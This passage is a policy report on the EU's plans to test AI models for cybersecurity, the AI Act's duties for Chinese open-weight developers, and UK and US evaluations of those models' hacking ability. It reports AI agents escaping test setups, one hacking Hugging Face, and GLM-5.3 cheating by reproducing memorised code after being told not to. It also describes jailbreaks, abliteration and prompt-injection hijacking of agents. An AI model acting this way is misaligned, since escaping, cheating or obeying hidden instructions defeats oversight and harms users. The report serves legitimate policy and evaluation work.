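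The Commission repeatedly urges organisations to start using already available AI models, including open-source ones, to find and fix flaws in their systems. The plan does not mention China, but Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, so an organisation that follows this advice could easily end up using a Chinese one. That would be another reason for ENISA to test such models.

The dispute over Mythos is a likelier influence on the Commission's plan than AI agents breaking out of their test setups. The plan discusses at length how hard it is for Europeans to get access to the best hacking models, but mentions no escapes. Stanciuc writes that the plan came after such escapes, and gives the example of an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, wrote on 28 July that this incident had come to light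 the week before, which was about two weeks after the Commission presented the plan. The hack itself may have begun earlier.

### The testing platform

The platform is for public authorities and companies that run critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists finance, energy, health, transport and public administration. These organisations are supposed to check whether an AI model can find flaws, fix them or respond to an attack well before they give it access to an important system.

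ENISA and the JRC will mostly provide the platform and its rules. ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, is to decide who can join and combine the results. Participants bring their own access keys (password-like codes for using a developer's online service), use their own tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their testing methods. A hospital without permission to use Mythos won't gain access by joining the platform. It would still have to ask Anthropic, and the Blueprint for structured access is meant to help with that.

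The arrangement with keys suits closed models. An open-weight model needs no key, but somebody has to provide a server to run it, and the plan doesn't specify who. The plan includes a separate promise to open the computing capacity of the EU's AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, for testing and running models for cyber defence. That capacity could be enough to run a large Chinese model, but the promise has no deadline, and the Commission does not connect it to the platform.

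Participants choose their own methods, so ENISA may find their results hard to combine unless it knows at least the exact model, the tasks and the number of tries behind each result. Confidentiality rules will limit what outsiders learn. Companies that contribute to the platform may receive combined results, but the Commission has not promised to publish them. ENISA will issue general guidance on using AI models securely.

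Much of the testing will take place on cyber ranges, simulated networks where attacks can't harm real systems. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can pledge their own ranges. The JRC also manages a platform that the Commission thinks it could upgrade, which may be why it set a deadline less than six months away.

That deadline is the end of 2026. News searches in early December found no report that the platform had opened.

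### How a hospital might use the platform

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI vulnerability scanner. The scanner is an agent that examines each computer on a network, looks for possible flaws, and tries to exploit them to check that they are real. Testing it on the hospital's real network is risky because even a failed attack can crash a machine, and that machine might be controlling a patient's infusion pump.

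The hospital's technicians therefore build a copy of the network on a cyber range. The copy has the same software versions and firewall settings, but the patients in its database are invented. The technicians plant 40 flaws, from outdated programs to weak passwords, and leave the scanner running overnight. By morning it has reported 50 flaws, of which 28 are ones they planted and 22 are false alarms.

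The scanner has found 28 of the planted flaws, or 70 percent, and 56 percent of its reports are correct. If each report takes two hours to check, the technicians have spent 44 hours on false alarms, more than a working week. Whether the scanner is worth having depends on how long they would have needed to find those flaws themselves. They also have to check whether it crashed anything or attacked a computer they had placed off limits.

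Next they could replace the scanner's closed model with a Chinese open-weight model and repeat the test. Even if the scanner then found only 24 flaws, the hospital might prefer the open-weight model because details of the hospital's network would stay on its own server. A hospital with nobody to maintain such a server might prefer the closed model.

The result would not apply perfectly to the real hospital. Medical device makers may not supply software that runs on a simulated computer, so the copy could lack the machines that worry the technicians most. Planted flaws are also already known, and a scanner that finds them may be much worse at finding new ones.

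The AI Office would also learn little from this test about whether the model is dangerous. If the model refuses to attack the simulated network, the hospital's scanner doesn't work, but the AI Office could see the refusal as a sign that the developer's safeguards are working.

### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The Commission distinguishes the two kinds of testing in two footnotes to the plan. According to one, tests for cyber defence check whether a model suits a particular security task, while evaluations for the AI Act assess what risks the model creates and how well the developer has reduced them. The Commission adds that the two need different skills and resources. According to the other footnote, the Commission's platform will mainly test uses of AI in cybersecurity, and its evaluation capacity will concentrate on systemic risk.

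The European Commission plans to select the evaluation capacity through a call. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and may also cover other areas, such as biotechnology. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission wants some of that expertise in Europe.

The capacity's work will be tied to the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models and to give the AI Office any resulting reports. The new capacity would be one such outsider. It will not certify models, and a good report will not amount to official approval. The Commission had not specified which models the capacity would assess or which benchmarks it would use, according to eWeek's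 *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*.

This arrangement works best for developers who cooperate. A developer that has not signed the Code has little reason to request an evaluation. The capacity could still download a Chinese open-weight model and evaluate it without asking the developer, as the JRC has done, but it is not clear who would pay. The Commission also wants the capacity to give early warning of risks, which would be a good reason to examine widely used models whether or not their developers take part.

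The AI Office has also done its own technical testing. In July 2025 it was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise was meant mainly to improve testing methods, and one lesson was that small changes in a test's design can change its result a lot.

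### What the AI Act asks of an open-weight developer

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that marks its recent changes, shows that Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A Chinese company can therefore fall under the Act without an office in Europe, for example by offering a model's weights for download there. The changes to the law took effect on 27 July 2026, and the most consequential of them postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

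Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. Its developer must meet the basic duties, and Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

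| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
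| The four duties in Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's MIT licence is very permissive, so V4.1-Flash should qualify for the exemption unless it poses systemic risk. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max can't qualify, because its weights are not public. Other models can be downloaded, but under stricter terms. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use is not free and open-source. A developer that tightens its licence may therefore take on more duties in Europe.

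The exemption also gives European firms that build on these models less recourse. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lets such a firm report a developer that breaks the rules. But if a firm complains that it received no documentation for an exempt model, the AI Office cannot act, because the developer had no duty to provide any.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but not to the models DeepSeek released in 2026.

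### The computing threshold

The main test for systemic risk is how much computation was used to train the model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The developer must tell the AI Office within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

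By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion of its 552 billion weights at each step, which gives about 96 billion operations per token. To reach 10^25 operations, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 104 trillion tokens. That is almost three times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

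On this estimate, V4.1-Flash could well be below the threshold, but the rule of thumb covers only the main phase of training. DeepSeek may have used a lot more computing for later phases, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback, and for generating artificial training text. This computing can also count towards the threshold under the Commission's guidelines.

The estimate also shows that the threshold could miss very capable models, because a model that stores a very large number of weights but uses few of them at a time needs much less computing to train. The Commission must update the threshold when technology changes. It can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its number of weights, its benchmark results and how many people use it. For models that power agents, the degree of autonomy and the ability to use tools can be decisive, according to Commission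 guidance. A Chinese model that was unusually good at hacking could therefore lose the open-source exemption even if it took little computing to train.

### Firms that modify a model

A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model could in principle become responsible for it as a new provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

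Ordinary fine-tuning almost never comes close to the threshold. By the same rule of thumb, training V4.1-Flash on 100 million tokens of a hospital's medical notes would take about 10^19 operations, less than 1/3,000 of even the substitute threshold. Removing a model's safeguards also usually takes little computing, so someone who publishes a version that no longer refuses harmful requests will normally not become its provider under the guidelines. The hospital may still have duties under other parts of the Act, depending on how it uses the model. A company that did cross the threshold would be responsible only for its own changes, unless the new model posed systemic risk.

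A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market with a licence that forbids use there. According to the guidelines, a European company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties.

### How the Commission enforces the rules

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models and demand access to them. Coverage sometimes cites Article 55 for this power, but that article obliges developers to evaluate their own models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

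The power to demand access matters much less for open-weight models, since the AI Office can download them like anyone else. But the download doesn't include a record of what the developer trained the model on, how much computing this took or which dangers the developer tested for. Article 91, which lets the Office request this information, is therefore probably the more useful power for a Chinese open-weight model.

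The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. The Chinese legal commentary mentioned earlier wrongly described the requests to more than 30 developers as being about systemic risk.

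Some of the security questions would make little sense for an open-weight model. Virkkunen asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, but an open-weight model's weights are already public. She also asked how developers monitor a model's use after release. DeepSeek can do this for its own service but not for a copy on someone else's server. Her question about how much access outside evaluators get is easy to answer, since they can download the weights.

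If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company only if it still doesn't answer, Euractiv reports. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that a company can be fined for refusing to provide information even if nothing is wrong with its model. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Collecting a fine from a Chinese start-up with no property in Europe might be difficult. Alibaba, which does business in many countries, has more to lose.

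The AI Office also has to choose its cases, because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July, according to Stan.

Searches found no case in which the Commission had publicly used its AI Act powers against a Chinese developer. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the August requests, so they may include Chinese ones. In January 2025 the AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over concerns that included government surveillance, military use and misuse by criminals, according to an internal document described in *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By October 2026 the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

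The Commission's August 2025 list of the first signatories of the Code of Practice included no Chinese company, though one may have signed since. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

### What a recall could achieve

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same ideas presumably apply to models. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting the product back from users or disabling it. The developer of a closed model can do either by switching off its service, as Anthropic did with Mythos in June.

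DeepSeek could withdraw V4.1-Flash but could not recall copies already downloaded. The MIT licence has no clause for revoking permission, so people could lawfully repost the files elsewhere. Altered copies are also a problem, as thousands of open-weight model versions without safeguards are already in circulation, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

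Whether a recall would still be worthwhile depends on what is wrong with the model. If testers found that a hidden trigger made it write insecure code, the people at risk would mostly be law-abiding users, such as companies and hospitals. Many of them would stop using the model once they heard about the recall, though a public warning might achieve nearly as much.

If the model helps criminals break into networks, a recall could even do some harm, because criminals would keep their copies while a careful hospital might give up a tool it was using to find its own security flaws.

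An order under Article 93 might also not reach every copy of a model, because the article concerns the model's provider. When a European company such as Mistral runs its own copy of a Chinese model and sells access to it, the provider is normally still the Chinese developer. The Commission could ask that developer to withdraw the model, but it may not be able to use Article 93 to make the European company switch off its copy.

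The EU's lawmakers foresaw some of this. In a recital to the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, they give a reason for telling the AI Office early about powerful models that a developer plans to release as open source: it may be harder to make such a model comply once it is out. The AI Office therefore has most influence before a release, though afterwards it can still put pressure on the developer over its online service and its next model.

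### Could the JRC's findings reach the AI Office?

Nobody has said publicly that the JRC will share its results on the Chinese models with the AI Office, but the results could be useful there.

The tests could help the Commission decide whether a model poses systemic risk, since it may consider benchmark results when making that designation. Pulse-Z links the JRC's earlier criticism of benchmarks to this decision. If a developer can make its model look better or worse on a test, the test is a poor basis for deciding which legal duties apply. A developer would find it harder to influence a comparison that the JRC ran on its own computers.

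A worrying result could also lead the AI Office to ask the developer for information or to start its own evaluation, for which the Commission may appoint independent experts. The Commission could not fine the developer based on a JRC score alone, such as a high score on hacking tasks, because it would have to show that the developer had broken one of its duties and give it a chance to respond. If the model was open-source and did not count as posing systemic risk, its developer had no duty under the Act to test for hacking ability.

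## What have American and British government tests of Chinese models found?

The closest published counterparts to the EU's tests come from UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. In 2026 most of their estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American models. American models kept improving, so even with a steady lag, increasingly powerful Chinese models became free to download. In December UK AISI found that a Chinese model could attack simulated company networks about as well as Mythos 5, which ENISA had spent months trying to get.

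### General ability

In May, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July it published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it, in December 2025.

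CAISI's method resembles the one Berestecki described for the JRC. CAISI downloaded the Chinese weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developers' services. To check for mistakes in the setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. A laboratory can do this check fairly cheaply without the developer's help, and the check would catch many errors.

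CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists scores for both Chinese models and three American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview (the first version of Mythos), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figures are rounded percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn browser flaws into attacks | No score | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
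| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 32 | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve advanced school mathematics | 96 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

The Chinese models are about level with the American ones in school mathematics and close behind on science questions, where every model scores above 90 percent, leaving little room to differ. They are far behind in hacking and on PortBench. V4-Pro's 32 percent on CTF-Archive is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and calculated the results for the rest.

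The May evaluation drew objections for using private benchmarks such as PortBench. Outsiders can't repeat the PortBench test or check whether its tasks are fair. The choice of benchmark matters a lot, since V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench but by only 7 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI, which gives sceptics some reason to want to see the tasks.

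The main reply is that public benchmarks become less reliable over time because their tasks and solutions end up in training data, and a model that has seen the solutions scores higher than its ability warrants. A similar discrepancy appeared in July, when CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private benchmark that Z.ai can't have trained on. Z.ai had placed the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. The reply is good but incomplete, because American developers could have trained on the public tasks too. CAISI has stronger support from CTF-Archive, a public benchmark that also shows a wide gap, and from UK AISI, which also found V4-Pro months behind using its own tasks.

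Critics also objected to CAISI's cost comparison for V4-Pro. Such comparisons depend on which American model the tester picks and whose prices it uses. A Chinese model looks very cheap next to an American frontier model, but may not next to a small American one. A reasonable answer is to compare only models of similar ability, on tasks that both can do. UK AISI did this in July and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. But it counted only tasks that both models solved every time, so the figures leave out harder tasks, where a cheap model may need many attempts.

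### How testers turn scores into months

Turning percentages into months takes two steps. The tester first combines the results from many benchmarks into a single figure for each model. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

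If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For CAISI's overall chart, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Because the method accounts for difficulty, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

On CAISI's charts, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one solves it about 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

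The second step is to place the model on a timeline. Suppose the best American ability has risen by 50 points a month, and a new Chinese model is 200 points below today's best. The American frontier was at that level four months ago, so the lag is four months. A simpler way is to find the American model with the most similar results and count the months between the two releases. UK AISI does this, as does CAISI in its comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2.

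A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, before the jump. That put GLM-5.2 four months behind, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as it did on ExploitBench.

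### Writing exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, so it can get a moderate score without completing an attack.

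UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its weights were public. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the last stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it for 20 on average. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3's exact score was 32.2 percent, and the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

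That average is well above the 57 percent that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's report earlier the same month, so the unnamed models were probably newer. This fits figures that Z.ai published in August, which put Mythos 5 at 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than on standard benchmarks. If Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, the training data would contain few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block them. The two institutes tested the American models with those filters switched off, so their results reflected skills that hardly anyone can copy through the public service. This explanation depends on a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

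Another Chinese model did much better within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, just ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8.

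Others have confirmed the improvement. CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks. It estimated a lag of about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones, but not from calling a competitor's model nearly as good as its own. An evaluation published in October by Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

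### From single tasks to whole attacks

UK AISI tests models on both the individual steps of an intrusion and the whole sequence, because a model that is good at each step may still lose track of the plan. Its July post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind frontier closed models in cyber ability. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025.

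The lower end of that estimate comes from 70 separate tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end of the headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Completing it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber ability even at release. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore at least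 seven months and possibly much more, which the headline figure doesn't make clear.

Kimi K3 later reached step 17 on average on the same range, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models the institutes had tested finished it in six and seven.

The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a similar test and reported in October that the model had completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10, but in a different set of scenarios, so the two results are not directly comparable. Counting every scenario completed at least once is also generous, and it gives little idea of how reliable the model is.

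Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke the rules of separate tests. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, and got the right answers that way. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports these violations. A score based only on the final answer therefore mixes what the model can work out with what it remembers.

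The strongest result for a Chinese model came on 8 December in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. UK AISI compared it with Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones.

The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The attack takes 23 steps and starts inside the network. Kimi finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

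The second range is a harder version in which the attacker starts outside, with no passwords, and faces machines with up-to-date software. Kimi finished it once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished it, though it reached step 21 and did about as well on average.

The third, Zero Energy, has no deliberate way in, and a security review found no known way in. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed. The best closed models in December were still clearly ahead, even though Kimi had caught up with a leading closed model from June.

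A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, ten attempts at Doing Life would cost about $420 and produce three successes. That is about $140 per success, which very few criminals would find too expensive.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. This does not contradict the December result, because UK AISI didn't test exploit development this time, and an attacker can get through many networks with stolen passwords and badly configured machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be level with Mythos 5 at getting through networks but well behind it at writing exploits.

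### Three successes out of ten

The difference between 3 out of 10 and 2 out of 10 is too small to show that Kimi is the better attacker, because another ten attempts could easily produce different results.

Kimi succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 65 percent. The interval contains every underlying success rate that fits the result reasonably well. If Kimi's true rate were below about 7 percent, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5 percent of the time. If it were above about 65 percent, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. Mythos 5 succeeded in 2 out of 10, which gives an interval of 3 to 56 percent.

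The two intervals overlap from 7 to 56 percent, so Kimi could be much better or much worse than Mythos 5 on this test. Two models with the same 25 percent success rate would still get different counts in about four out of five such comparisons.

If the true rates were 30 and 20 percent, UK AISI would need around 300 attempts with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $42 per attempt, testing Kimi would cost about $12,600. A government institute could afford that, but each attempt can also take a long time.

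The 12 failures on Zero Energy also leave the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeded 22 percent of the time would still fail 12 times in a row in one case out of 20. The average number of steps is more informative here than the number of finished attacks, because failed attempts also count towards it. UK AISI's statement that the two models perform "comparably" fits its evidence well. Any test by ENISA or the JRC with ten runs per model would have the same limits.

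### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ from one tester to another, and even for the same model.

| Model | Tester | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| V4-Pro | UK AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 5 |
| V4-Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber ability | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 4 |
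| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber ability | About 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | Three new ranges | About 4½ |

The research group Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on that index, compared with CAISI's figure of about four months.

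Much of the variation comes from the tasks. GLM-5.2 looks closer to the frontier on separate cyber tasks than on a long attack. This may mean Chinese models are worse at sticking to a long plan, but UK AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them. The institute also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan.

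The lag also depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but nobody could download it until November, which makes the lag about five months. The start date is less certain, because a lag should be measured from the first closed model to reach the same level. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges in April, Kimi's lag would be more than six months.

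Small differences in setup also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint assessment. Because the best American models improve quickly, a difference of a few points can change the estimated gap between Chinese and American models by weeks.

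All these figures are past measurements of the strongest Chinese models at the time. Smaller models, such as those that fit on a single computer, are further behind. ENISA's July figure of 9 to 12 months was instead a forecast of when open models might catch up with the frontier at that time. UK AISI now expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### What safeguards can still do

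The only developer safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the training to refuse harmful requests, because filters and monitoring run on the developer's own service.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench. Those tasks look like ordinary security research, and a criminal can phrase a request that way too. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

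Other Chinese models' safeguards were little more effective. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's tasks, and the testers asked again. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but those models had the protection of Anthropic's service, which no downloaded model can have.

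Even if a model refused every harmful request, an attacker could remove its refusals by fine-tuning it or by using abliteration, a method that finds the internal pattern accompanying a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI did not test any altered versions, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Hijacking is a different danger, in which the user is the victim. For example, an agent reading a company's email may come across a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, which it should ignore. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used a program to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

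For a European company that wants to use GLM-5.2 as an office assistant, the hijacking result is probably more important than the refusals, because criminals have a strong motive to remove the refusals, while the company would presumably keep the model's defences against hijacking. CAISI's report does not cover political bias or hidden triggers, which might also worry a company.

### Simulated networks and real ones

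The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company. The attacker starts inside the network, the designers built in a way through, no defender is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Many organisations have systems like that, though a large bank should not.

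The December ranges are more realistic because they include antivirus software, and one also has up-to-date machines and an attacker who starts outside the network. They still lack cloud services, which many companies rely on, and security staff who notice an intrusion and cut off the attacker. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on the one range without a planted way in.

A simulation can also make a model look weaker than it would be in practice. The attempts have a fixed computing budget, and nobody helps the model when it gets stuck. A skilled criminal could step in at that point, or use the model only for the parts it does well.

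Defenders can use the same skills. A security team can use a model that turns flaws into working exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and to decide which repair is most urgent. Fasano and colleagues note that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A hospital without such access can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to look for weaknesses in its own network, if it can afford the hardware.

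But attackers got the model on the same day, and they don't have to repair anything. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. For an organisation without that access, preparation mostly means ordinary measures such as installing updates and limiting what each account can do, which UK AISI also recommends.

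## What can such tests reveal about hidden or political behaviour, and what can they miss?

A test on an isolated computer can show quite reliably whether a downloaded model sends anything to its developer. Tests can also reveal a political slant if the testers ask in enough languages and vary their wording. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know what it is will probably never type it. Neither ENISA nor the JRC has said it is looking for slant or triggers, but other researchers have published studies showing how such tests work and where they fail.

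### Where the data goes

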